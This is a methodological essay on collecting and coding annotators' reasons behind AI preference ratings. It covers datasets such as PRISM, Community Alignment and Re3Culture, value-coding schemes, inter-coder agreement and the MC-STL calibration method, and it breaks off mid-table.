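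*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) provides evidence that PRISM's replies to a given prompt differed too little in the values they expressed. The researchers had a language model pick the most traditional of PRISM's replies to each prompt, then trained another model on those picks. With one of the training methods they tried, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its original version on traditional values in only 56% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The figure rose to 81% when they repeated the training with replies that a model had written under the instruction to "represent diverse values". Annotators can hardly choose by their values, or give them as a reason, if all the replies express the same ones.

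The same team used these more varied replies in its own dataset, Community Alignment, and asked annotators to explain individual choices. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four replies. Annotators explained 44% of their choices, or about 103,000. One preferred a reply for its "measured advice" and because it recognised that children develop at their own pace.

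The 44% is a share of choices rather than people. Every annotator had to complete ten training conversations and justify every choice in them, so everyone who finished training had written some explanations. In the main phase, the team asked annotators to justify 28% of annotations. But some annotators completed far more conversations than others (median 26, maximum 249), so a few people could have written a large share of the explanations.

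Requiring explanations means paying some people to write them and others to read them. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Auditors graded samples of the explanations as high, medium or low quality, and a group of annotators could leave training only when at least 85% of its explanations were medium or high. The team later removed people who kept writing poor explanations, copied and pasted, or seemed to have used an AI tool.

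These checks discourage empty answers, but an auditor can judge only whether an explanation is clear and relevant, not whether it gives the annotator's real reason. The checks may also favour people who write well. Annotators had to write in English so that the auditors could read their explanations, even though 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. An Italian annotator, for example, would read four replies in Italian, choose one and explain the choice in English, which may have no close equivalent for the words she uses to describe what matters to her.

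### Ranking values before answering

Even with a good explanation, the researcher has to infer which value lies behind it and, if there are two, which mattered more. For their own dataset, Re3Culture, Yao and colleagues had participants choose and rank the values themselves. They recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. Recruiters checked that each participant belonged to the culture by considering nationality, language, family background, length of residence and sense of identity. They also sought a spread of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups.

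Participants first completed two standard questionnaires about their general values. They then chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote and ranked three to five principles about how people should behave. Next, they picked a concrete question on the topic from a pool that the researchers assembled from chatbot conversations and other datasets. They could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance in their culture, for distinctiveness and for realism.

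For each question, participants saw a list of values that might apply. They selected the relevant ones, added any that were missing and ranked them by importance. They then wrote an answer guided by their ranking and listed responses they would consider inappropriate. Participants did this once for their own views and once for what they believed their community expected. The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions. It cost about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea, and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and management.

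The rankings can distinguish between people who give the same answer. Two participants from Singapore were asked whether neighbours should press people to keep their air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave, and both said it should be a personal choice. One had ranked educating people with facts highest, followed by using resources responsibly, while the other had ranked people's freedom to run their own lives highest. If the electricity supply were about to fail, the first participant might well accept some pressure from the neighbours, while the second might not.

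To check the rankings, Yao and colleagues had a language model compare them with the written answers. The answers fitted the chosen values in 95.3% of cases. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the share fell to 84.5%, so the order carries some information. But participants had to write an answer that followed from their ranking, so a good match mainly shows that they followed the instructions. Without a list, they might have reached the same answer for some other reason. A list also depends on who wrote it, although participants could add to this one.

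Ranking values for every question is slow. Giving each person one general questionnaire and applying the results everywhere would be much less work. Re3Culture offers a rare test of this shortcut. One of its questionnaires measures the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The researchers had GPT-5.4 assign each value that a participant ranked for a concrete question to one of these ten, then checked whether the participant's questionnaire put pairs of values in the same order. It did so about 53% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

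The questionnaires were of some use, since a participant's own questionnaire predicted her rankings better than the questionnaires of people with very different values did. The test was also hard, because the scoring gave the top-ranked value 2 points and every other selected value 1, so it compared the value a participant put first only with others she also considered relevant. A questionnaire might do better at predicting which values she would select at all. GPT-5.4's categorization errors probably also pushed the result closer to 50%. Still, 53% accuracy is far too low to rely on a general questionnaire for predicting which value a person will put first in a particular case.

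One reason may be that the order changes with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of the total weight). On questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). Participants chose their own topics, so this reversal could partly reflect different people answering different questions. But the same person could easily want everyone to obey traffic laws and also want to decide for herself whom to marry. If so, a value can guide her judgement across cases even if its rank varies.

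Re3Culture gives another reason not to rely on labels. On the Schwartz questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not much smaller than the average gap of 0.354 between cultures.

### Interviews

When a person ranks "loyalty" above "honesty", an interviewer can ask what they mean by each, which the ranking alone does not show. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

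The interview is about what a person pays attention to when choosing well. The researchers follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a close friend. You want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical necessity, but quiet counts as a value because it reflects something you cherish about friendship.

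This definition is meant to draw out more than slogans. A participant might begin with "pro-choice", which gives a chatbot little guidance on how to talk to the girl. One criterion from the interviews was whether the chatbot could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Another was whether it could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. The two criteria come from opposite political camps, but a single reply could satisfy both.

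The system records each value on a "values card", a short description of what matters to the person in that context. Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for the situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to another judged wiser. In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% considered the final graph fair even if their own value had not been judged the wisest.

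People can feel well represented even if their reasons were recorded inaccurately. They may readily agree with an elegant statement that a chatbot made from their halting answer. Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what was important to them. That helps if the aim is to find values that people endorse on reflection, but if the aim is to explain a rating they gave last week, the interview may produce a reason they did not have at the time.

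The method also leaves out instrumental reasons by design. Annotator C requires the chatbot to ask how much the brother owes, which looks instrumental, so the interviewer would probably press him for something deeper, such as care for the man's circumstances. A developer who wants to improve the reply might find the original complaint more useful. An interview also takes far longer than a rating, so researchers can realistically interview annotators about a few prompts but not about thousands.

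Researchers can also interview annotators themselves. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a project in which researchers worked closely with annotators, instead of leaving them to work alone and remotely, as they rated texts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. The study reports that this collaboration can improve annotation, though it obviously takes much more of the researchers' time.

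### Why a forced choice can hide a reason

These methods all add a reason to a judgement, but sometimes the judgement itself is the problem. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examine what happens when a person with several strong priorities has to choose between two outputs. In their model, the person cares about the system's whole decision rule, F, which fixes an output for every possible input. She has m priorities, and a separate function for each, u₁(F) to uₘ(F), scores rules by that priority alone. She may not be able to combine these scores into one.

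Asking an annotator to compare two outputs for a single input can fail to capture what she wants, even if she is certain about it. Suppose she wants a chatbot to treat two political parties equally, either by joking about both or by refusing to joke about either. A researcher shows her a joke about the first party and a polite refusal, and asks which is better. She can't say, because it depends on what the chatbot does when a user asks for a joke about the second party. Flanigan and Si call such a priority inseparable. They prove that these comparisons can't reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities at all, even to a researcher who already suspects they exist. In a text box, the annotator could write that either reply is fine as long as both parties get the same treatment.

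A person may also have priorities that clearly apply to a case but conflict. Flanigan and Si's example is a runaway trolley that will kill either 1,000 strangers or your mother. Saving as many people as possible and protecting your family are both important, and you may be unable to decide which matters more. In the opposite case, the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and you have no reason to choose either.

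The usual reward model can't distinguish an annotator who is torn from one who is indifferent. Another annotator, E, might compare a reply that advises the man to stop lending to his brother with one that advises him to continue. For E, the first reply scores 3 points higher on autonomy and the second scores 3 points higher on loyalty. Their total scores are equal, so Bradley–Terry gives each reply a probability of one half. It gives the same probabilities for an annotator who doesn't care about either consideration.

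Instead of tossing a coin, E might always favor loyalty, or always choose the first reply on the screen to finish quickly. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved their indecision in ways that did not match the learning system's assumptions. The system learned these people's priorities less accurately, by a large margin on some measures and a modest one on others. Because the people were simulated and decided by a small set of known features, the results do not show how often real annotators feel torn. Flanigan and Si's examples also mainly concern simpler decisions than a chatbot's, such as who should receive a scarce resource, although they argue that the same limits apply wherever comparisons are used as evidence of values.

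### Wording, timing and permission to be undecided

A researcher who wants to explain ratings should ask annotators about the ratings they gave. The PRISM prompt about an ideal interaction works well for collecting suggestions for a better chatbot, but "Why did you prefer this reply to the others?" would have been better for collecting reasons. Asking what would have changed the annotator's mind might reveal still more, because it would distinguish A from C, who gave the same rating.

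Researchers should also tell annotators whose standards to apply. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told annotators to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Yao and colleagues collected personal views and perceived community expectations separately, and found that the two were similar but not the same. If the instructions don't specify whose standards to use, one annotator may explain what offends her and another what she thinks would offend her neighbours, and the researcher could mistake this for a difference in values.

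Choosing when to ask annotators for their reasons involves a trade-off. In Re3Culture, participants ranked their values before writing an answer, which ties the answer to the values but may steer it. In Community Alignment, annotators chose first and explained afterwards, so the question could not influence that choice, but they could invent a justification for it. Explaining may alter judgements too. PRISM participants gave their feedback at the end of a conversation, when they may have forgotten why they preferred one of the opening replies. The best time to ask about a rating is probably just after it, while the annotator still remembers the reply and before she sees the next one.

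Requiring a reason for every rating is expensive and probably encourages tired annotators to repeat themselves. Making all reasons optional leaves the researcher with only what the most motivated annotators choose to write. A compromise is to require reasons for only some ratings, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did in their main phase. If the researcher selects these ratings at random, the reasons given should be representative of those behind the other ratings. Annotators may take more care over ratings they know they will have to explain, so it would also help not to tell them in advance which ones these are.

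Finally, annotators need a way to report that they can't decide. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the system needed considerably fewer questions to learn a person's priorities when it allowed this. Indecision is informative because it shows that the two options are close or that strong priorities conflict. Even a single "undecided" button helped, but separate buttons for "I'm torn" and "I don't mind" would distinguish E from the annotator who doesn't care. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to describe their priorities in writing first, then interpreting their choices in that light. Real annotators, unlike simulated ones, might also press "undecided" to get through hard cases faster, so researchers should ask for a short explanation there too.

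## Sorting reasons into values, requirements and intentions

Annotators who share a reason rarely put it in the same words. One writes "Family comes first" and another writes "You don't turn your back on your own brother". Before a researcher can count how often loyalty lies behind a low rating, someone has to decide that both rationales express it. Social scientists call this coding. A code is a word or short phrase for what a piece of text expresses, and a coder attaches it to every rationale that fits. Researchers can draw the codes from the rationales themselves or take them from a theory, and either people or a language model can apply them.

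### Codes drawn from the rationales

Thematic analysis is a common way to build codes from the text. A researcher first reads the rationales without sorting them. She then gives each one a provisional code close to its wording, such as "family first", "his own choice" or "didn't ask the amount". Next, she merges codes that overlap and splits codes that cover too much. She might merge "didn't ask the amount" and "didn't ask why the brother needs it" into "facts before advice". Finally, she rereads the rationales to check that each one still fits its code. If she finds "He's family, but enough is enough" under "family first", she has to move it or define the code more narrowly.

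This method can turn up reasons that nobody expected, but it depends on the reader noticing them, and a reader with a different background might notice others. It also takes a lot of the researcher's time.

*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares qualitative research of this kind with ordinary annotation, using 101 papers on annotating subjective text. In annotation projects, researchers usually fix the labels in advance. Crowdworkers who had no part in writing the labels then apply them until the dataset is large enough. In qualitative research, the people who write the codes normally apply them too. They revise the codes as they go and stop when further reading brings up nothing new. Wan and colleagues argue that annotation mostly records what a text contains, while qualitative researchers also look for the concerns or purposes behind it.

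They recommend that annotation projects borrow some of these habits. Annotators should get extra reward for interpreting a text, be free to add to the labels, describe their own experiences and values, and give reasons for their choices. The research team should also annotate a sample first and look for as many readings of it as possible. This advice is sensible, but the position paper did not test whether following it produces better data. Its main example is an imagined case in which a social worker, a lawyer and a journalist each use a different standard to judge which of two explanations of card skimming is more harmful.

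### Codes taken from a theory

A researcher can start from a published list of values instead of building a new set of codes. Schwartz's theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature).

The other popular list comes from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) uses the current version, which has six foundations. They are care (avoiding harm to others), equality (equal treatment and outcomes), proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty (to one's own group), authority (respect for legitimate leaders and tradition) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). An older version, still in use,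 has a single fairness foundation in place of equality and proportionality.

A ready-made list of values saves time and makes studies easier to compare. But it works only if the list covers what annotators care about and a coder can recognise a value from a sentence or two. The first condition may not hold for chatbot replies. Schwartz's list describes what people want from life, and the moral foundations describe what they consider right and wrong, so neither has an obvious category for the complaint that a reply rambles.

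A questionnaire avoids the second assumption. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) used one to measure annotators' moral foundations and grouped the annotators by their scores, without coding anything they wrote. It found no significant relationship between these scores and the annotators' gender or age, which is another sign that demographic labels are poor proxies for values. But Re3Culture showed that a general questionnaire is a poor guide to which value a person will put first in a particular case.

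### Coding the four reasons in the loan example

The four rationales about the brother's loan show how much depends on the list.

| Annotator | Rationale | Code from reading | Schwartz's values | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Family comes first" | Value: loyalty | Benevolence | Loyalty |
| B | "He has a right to say no" | Value: autonomy | Self-direction | None |
| C | "It should have asked how much is owed" | Requirement: facts before advice | None | None |
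| D | "He wanted help refusing and got it" | Intention: the user's purpose | None | None |

The moral foundations fit only A's reason. B's reason is clearly moral, but none of the six foundations is about a person's freedom to decide. Trager and colleagues have an extra code, "thin morality", for moral judgements that do not clearly refer to any foundation. Without it, a coder might put B's reason under proportionality, reasoning that the man earned the money and deserves to keep it. The results would then include a value that B never mentioned.

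A second coder could reasonably disagree with every row. She might put A under tradition instead of benevolence. She might code B as an intention, on the reading that B describes what the user wanted, which was permission to refuse. She might see the value of care behind C's requirement. She might read D's comment as respect for the man's wishes, which would give D the same value as B.

That last disagreement would change the findings. If B and D both value autonomy, autonomy explains both 5s. Otherwise it explains only B's 5.

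Coders can reduce such disagreements by asking whether a reason would also apply to a completely different request, which suggests a value, or whether changing this one reply would satisfy it, which suggests a requirement. Some reasons are both. "Family comes first" applies to many requests, but the chatbot could also satisfy A by advising the man to help his brother. It is therefore better to allow several codes per rationale, and to record whether the annotator stated the value or the coder inferred it.

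### What annotators wrote about harmful images

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, used both approaches on real comments. They took 1,000 images and the prompts behind them from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of prompts designed to make image generators produce harmful pictures. They recruited 637 annotators through the website Prolific, from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each annotator saw about 50 images with their prompts and rated how harmful they found each one and how harmful others would find it. They ticked reasons such as "violent" or "stereotype" and could also leave a comment.

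The annotators left 5,372 comments, on 16.8% of the ratings. A third of the annotators (213) never commented, while 90 of them (14%) wrote more than 20 comments each, or at least 35% of all comments. The researchers also started with the images that had the most comments, so their themes mainly describe what frequent commenters thought of the images that drew the most reaction. The researchers did not write a formal list of codes or measure whether a second reader would have found the same themes.

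The tick-boxes did not cover several of these themes, including image quality. The instructions did not mention image quality either, but annotators often described distorted faces as disturbing. One annotator dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another took the distortion in a different image as a sign of pain. Annotators also expressed emotions, most often fear, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these concerned violent images, but the next largest number concerned images marked as not harmful, so annotators could be frightened by an image without judging it harmful.

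Another theme was how the image related to its prompt. The instructions told annotators to concentrate on the image, but many judged the prompt as well, and some wrote that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture. When an image did not match its prompt, annotators often counted the mismatch towards its harmfulness. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. One annotator wrote that the image showed a man covered in blood. Another wrote that some people might find it violent, but that it was described as paint. The second annotator considered the intention behind the prompt and the first apparently did not, but neither annotator's values can be inferred with much confidence from these comments.

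Annotators in every group thought that others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated harm to themselves at 0.77 on average and harm to others at 1.13, while women gave averages of 0.98 and 1.21. The gap was smallest among Black annotators (1.09 and 1.23). Removing the 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed the difference between men's and women's gaps, so women's reactions to pictures of women probably did not cause it.

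The researchers write that annotators were more consistent when rating harm to themselves, but their agreement scores were higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568). Annotators may share an idea of what offends people in general even when their own reactions differ. This matters for coding because a comment such as "some may find it offensive" describes a concern that the annotator attributes to other people, and a coder who records it as the annotator's own value has probably made a mistake.

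According to the study's abstract, the guidelines influenced both which images annotators flagged and the moral judgements in their comments. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers did not vary the guidelines. Annotators also went beyond their instructions by judging prompts or image quality, which shows that the guidelines did not limit their reasoning to what was asked. To find out whether guidelines change people's judgements, the researchers would have to give different versions to randomly chosen groups. Some influence is likely, though. Annotators had to say whether images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and someone who has just considered a box marked "sexual" may well mention nudity in her comment.

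### How well GPT-4o recognised moral foundations

To count the moral foundations in the comments, Wang and colleagues also gave the language model GPT-4o a definition and an example of each foundation and had it code every comment. To check its accuracy, they ran it on 5,000 Reddit posts and comments from Trager and colleagues' collection, which trained people had already coded.

The test uses two measures. Precision is the share of the model's codes that match the human codes, and recall is the share of the human codes that the model finds. A model can get high recall by coding everything as purity, or high precision by coding only the most obvious case. The F1 score combines the two, and it is high only if both are high:

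F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Foundation | Posts with this human code | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1,282 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Equality | 865 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Authority | 982 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Loyalty | 545 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Proportionality | 958 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Purity | 456 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

By these figures, GPT-4o found about 90 of the 456 purity posts and wrongly labeled about 200 others as purity. Even for care, it missed more than half of the posts. Some of these errors may come from the human codes, since people also disagree about moral foundations. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the study's moral findings depend on GPT-4o's codes.

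The first finding is that 24.4% of the comments expressed a moral concern. In the Reddit test, GPT-4o assigned every foundation less often than people did, so the true share could be considerably higher. It could also be lower, because comments about images differ from Reddit posts and nobody checked the model's codes against human codes for these comments. The researchers also found no prompt words linked to comments about proportionality, but this is weak evidence about annotators because the model misses four out of five cases.

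Wang and colleagues also found that annotators gave higher harm ratings when their comments expressed care, equality or purity. The link was strongest for purity, the foundation that GPT-4o recognised worst. Random errors usually make a link look weaker, so they are unlikely to have created this one, but a systematic error could have. If GPT-4o codes any expression of revulsion as purity, it will include comments such as "This is disgusting", which repeat a high harm rating without explaining it. People who write that will give high ratings whatever their values are.

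An annotator commented that an image for the prompt "Signs of an early pregnancy" contained some nudity and favoured one ethnicity. GPT-4o coded the comment as both purity and equality. The annotator may care about both, or may only have been reporting what the task asked about.

The findings on image quality, prompts and harm to others do not have this problem, because they come from the researchers' own reading and the annotators' ratings.

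### A scheme of 51 codes

Sorting can also start from a theory. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses what 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset wrote, in an average of 40 words, when asked how an AI model should behave. Their answers are general wishes, not reasons for particular ratings, so many are closer to requirements than to values.

One researcher read all the answers and gave 400 of them provisional codes. The team then had a language model build its own codes as it processed the answers. Its codes were useful at first but became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew. The team then adapted ValueCompass, a published scheme based on Schwartz's theory, by adding two codes and changing three. Of the resulting 51 codes, 39 come under Schwartz's ten values and 12 under two further headings, usability and human-likeness. The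 researcher marked each value in an answer as wanted, unwanted or mixed.

Participants most often asked for truthfulness (49%), followed by helpfulness and friendship (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and safety (21%). They disagreed about whether an AI model should seem human. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 131 wanted it and 76 didn't.

Five of the ten most common codes, including truthfulness and usefulness, come from the two headings outside Schwartz's ten values. A coder using only Schwartz's list would have had to leave these wishes out or force them into a category such as benevolence. Participants never asked for ten of the codes, all from the Schwartz part of the list, including wealth, inner harmony and a sense of belonging. Their absence isn't surprising, but it shows that a theory of human lives can fit judgements of software poorly.

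People whose reasons fit the same code can still disagree. Among the requests for truthfulness, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, while others wanted all sides of an issue or unpopular facts. A chatbot that always followed the experts would please some of these people and annoy others. The percentages also depend on how the researchers separated the codes. Honesty, which only 9% of participants requested, had its own code, but a coder could easily put "be honest" under truthfulness.

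### Agreement between coders

To find out how much the results depend on the coder, researchers have two people code the same texts independently. The share of texts on which they agree can be misleading, because two coders who rarely use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders check 100 rationales for loyalty. Each finds it in ten, but only six of these are the same. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither marked, so their observed agreement is 0.92. If each had marked ten at random, their expected agreement would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. The lower figure is a useful warning, because the coders agreed on only six of the 14 rationales in which at least one of them saw loyalty.

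Some researchers also report an adjusted kappa for rare codes. For two coders and a yes-or-no decision, it equals twice the observed agreement minus one. In this example it is 0.84, mostly because the coders agree about where loyalty is absent. A reader who sees only this figure could easily think the coders recognise loyalty reliably.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person code 10% of the answers, and the two coders' kappa was 0.49. A language model using the same scheme agreed with human coding slightly more, with a kappa of 0.55 on that sample and 0.51 on the full data. The full-data figure may be too high because the main coder had seen the model's codes before doing her own coding. The second coder had not seen them, so the 0.49 is more reliable. The model assigned codes more freely than the main coder did, but nine of the ten most common codes were the same, so the order of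 the wishes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Most of the disagreement between the two people seems to have come from a few codes, such as customisation, that each understood in her own consistent way. Discussing the definitions beforehand would probably have reduced the disagreement, but it would not necessarily have made the codes more accurate, since the two could have settled on the same wrong reading.

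Moral foundations are hard to code, even for trained annotators. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports low to moderate agreement among 23 trained annotators who coded 35,108 tweets, with the lowest agreement on authority, loyalty and purity. For images, *MoralCLIP* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.417 for care but only 0.184 for fairness. Agreement also varies by topic. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, found high kappa values in only about half of the topic areas, perhaps those most openly about morality. A finding about care therefore deserves more trust than one about loyalty or purity, unless the study reports good agreement for those codes too.

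Researchers can also raise agreement in ways that do not make the codes more accurate. Wan and colleagues describe a study of irony in tweets where kappa was initially 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition of irony and added the label "ambiguous". Two experts then coded the whole dataset with a kappa of 0.92. Part of the improvement probably came from the clearer definition, but the new label also gave the coders an option for hard cases, and the two experts may think more alike than the original annotators did.

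Trager and colleagues warn that pushing for high agreement can suppress real variation in moral judgement. They told their coders to aim for consistency without ignoring their own beliefs. Yet they trained 27 students for two months and chose five to do most of the coding, partly because those five agreed well with others. This selection may have removed people who saw morality differently as well as careless coders. The coders as a group were more liberal than the average American. If they all overlook the same kind of loyalty, their agreement will be high and kappa will not reveal the omission.

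Good agreement also can't reveal a missing code. Two coders using only the six moral foundations could agree perfectly that C's complaint contains none of them, and someone reading their codes might conclude that C had no reason worth recording. In the image study, none of the six foundations covered distorted faces, which the researchers discovered only because they also read the comments without a list. Anyone using a ready-made list should therefore first read a sample of rationales without it, then include a code for reasons that don't fit and report how often coders used it. If coders used that code for half of the rationales, the list is wrong for the task.

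The coders should also work without seeing the ratings. A coder who knows that D gave the reply a 5 may be more inclined to read his comment as support for autonomy, like B's. The codes would then match the ratings partly because the coder used the ratings to choose them.

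## Grouping ratings by the reasons given for them

After coding the rationales, a researcher can group the ratings that seem to rest on the same value and check whether those ratings are easier to predict. Coding by hand is slow, so Parappan and Henao automated most of the process. Their system, the MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learner (MC-STL), sorts ratings into value groups and learns to predict each group's rating of a text.

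They tested grouping by rationale on ValuePrism, a dataset from *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 31,000 human-written situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Each situation comes with a few relevant values, rights and duties, each with a short explanation and a rating of whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either.

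GPT-4 wrote the values, rights, duties and explanations in ValuePrism and also chose the ratings. Parappan and Henao describe the rationales as explaining an annotator's judgement, but no person gave these ratings. The results can show that the method works as designed, but they are much weaker evidence about why people disagree.

### From rationales to value groups

MC-STL first uses a language model to turn each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings usually get similar vectors, so "Family comes first" should end up close to "You don't turn your back on your own brother".

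K-means, a standard method, then groups the vectors into K clusters. It starts with K points, assigns each vector to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of the vectors assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Ratings whose rationales fall into the same cluster form a value group.

K-means can't determine the number of groups, K, so Parappan and Henao ran it with every K from 2 to 6 and had GPT-4o summarise the rationales in each group. A psychologist then read the summaries and chose the largest K at which the groups were still distinct and interpretable. For ValuePrism's duties, this was three, with one group about care and compassion, one about obeying the law and preventing harm, and one about dignity, autonomy, truth and fairness. With four groups, the themes of care and avoiding harm began to repeat.

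The groups are much broader than the values in the example of the brother's loan. Annotator B's value, autonomy, would share a group with truth and fairness, although someone who cares about one of these may not care much about the others. The four groups for rights also overlap, since the summaries of two of them centre on personal autonomy. The psychologist judged GPT-4o's summaries, which can make a cluster seem more coherent than it is.

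Another expert might also have read the same clusters differently, so the name of a value group is partly one reader's interpretation. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that people disagree about which values a social media post expresses. The researchers built a system that learns how each user interprets posts from a few examples, and people agreed with its predictions more than with one another.

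Clustering can also group reasons that share wording but express different values. Parappan and Henao clustered rights and duties separately because rights often begin with "Right to", and the method might otherwise have sorted the rationales by that phrase. With real annotators, "Family comes first" and "Family shouldn't come first here" might well end up in the same cluster because they share most of their words.

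### How the predictor uses the groups

The predictor turns the text x into a vector, e(x), and learns one more vector, v_k, for each value group k. It adds the two:

f(x, k) = e(x) + v_k.

If a rating belongs to several groups, the predictor adds all of their vectors. A small neural network, o, then turns the result into a single number, and a formula converts this into the probability of a positive rating:

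p = 1 / (1 + e^−(o(f) + b)),

where b is a constant that the predictor also learns. Because the network processes the text and the group together, belonging to a group can matter more for some texts than for others. The loyalty vector might lower the prediction for advice about a brother's loan and leave the prediction for a recipe almost unchanged.

When the scale has a middle category, such as "unsure", the predictor estimates the probability that the rating is above the lowest category and the probability that it is above the middle one. If these are 0.7 and 0.4, the probabilities of the low, middle and high categories are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

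For choices between two replies, MC-STL changes the Bradley–Terry formula so that each reply has a separate score for each value group:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r_A,k − r_B,k) / t_k)).

The temperature t_k controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the probability for group k. With separate scores, the advice to stop lending can score high for autonomy and low for loyalty.

Training minimises a total penalty with three parts:

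Penalty = Σ cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ α_k KL_k + λ₂ Σ ‖v_k‖².

Cross-entropy penalises each prediction according to how little probability it gave to the actual rating. The third part discourages very large group vectors, which could fit chance patterns in the training data. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third parts.

The middle part compares the predictions for a whole group with that group's ratings. If group k has n_k ratings, of which a share y_k are positive, and the predictor's share of positive ratings is q_k, then

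KL_k = n_k × [y_k ln(y_k / q_k) + (1 − y_k) ln((1 − y_k) / (1 − q_k))].

Suppose a loyalty group has 100 ratings, of which 20% are positive. KL_k is about 19.3 if the predictor's share is 50%, about 2.6 if it is 30%, and zero if it is 20%. The weight α_k is larger for groups whose ratings differ most from the average, because a predictor trained on everyone's ratings would otherwise tend to fit them poorly.

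MC-STL calculates q_k as the share of predictions above y_k, which it counts as positive, rather than as the average prediction. If it predicted 0.25 for every rating in the loyalty group, the average would be close to the true 0.20, but every prediction would count as positive and the penalty would be very large. The penalty therefore pushes the predictor to place about a fifth of its predictions for this group above 0.20. This doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate, so Parappan and Henao measured their accuracy separately.

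### Calibration within groups

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the ratings it gives a 70% chance of being positive are positive. It can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every group. Suppose there are 100 ratings based on loyalty, of which 20 are positive, and 100 based on autonomy, of which 80 are positive. A predictor that gives every rating a 50% chance of being positive is calibrated overall, since 100 of the 200 ratings are positive, but it is 30 percentage points too high for the loyalty ratings and 30 too low for the autonomy ratings.

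To measure calibration within a group, Parappan and Henao sorted the predictions into ten bins by size, compared each bin with the share of ratings that were actually positive, and fitted a straight line:

actual share = bias + slope × predicted share.

A perfect predictor has a bias of 0 and a slope of 1. Suppose that in one group, 30% of the ratings given a 10% chance of being positive are positive, and 70% of those given a 90% chance are. The slope is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5 and the bias is 0.25. The predictor is overconfident, because its predictions are more extreme than the actual rates.

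On ValuePrism's duties, a predictor trained only on each situation's majority rating had a calibration line with an average slope of 0.56 and a bias of 0.33. By that line, when it predicted a 10% chance of a positive rating, about 39% of the ratings were positive. MC-STL had a slope of 1.00 and a bias of 0.00, and its slope varied much less between groups. Removing the group penalty lowered the slope to 0.91 and raised the bias to 0.07, so the penalty improved calibration.

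### Gains over majority ratings

Parappan and Henao used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the system separates positive from negative ratings. With two categories, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive rating gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

They compared MC-STL with a predictor trained on majority ratings. Two of the datasets contain real people's ratings but no rationales, so the researchers grouped those ratings by demographic labels instead. One is DICES, which *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced to study how different populations judge chatbot safety. The other, DIVE, contains safety ratings of generated images.

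| Dataset | Source of the ratings | Basis of the groups | Number of groups | AUC, majority ratings | AUC, MC-STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism duties | GPT-4 | Rationales | 3 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| ValuePrism rights | GPT-4 | Rationales | 4 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
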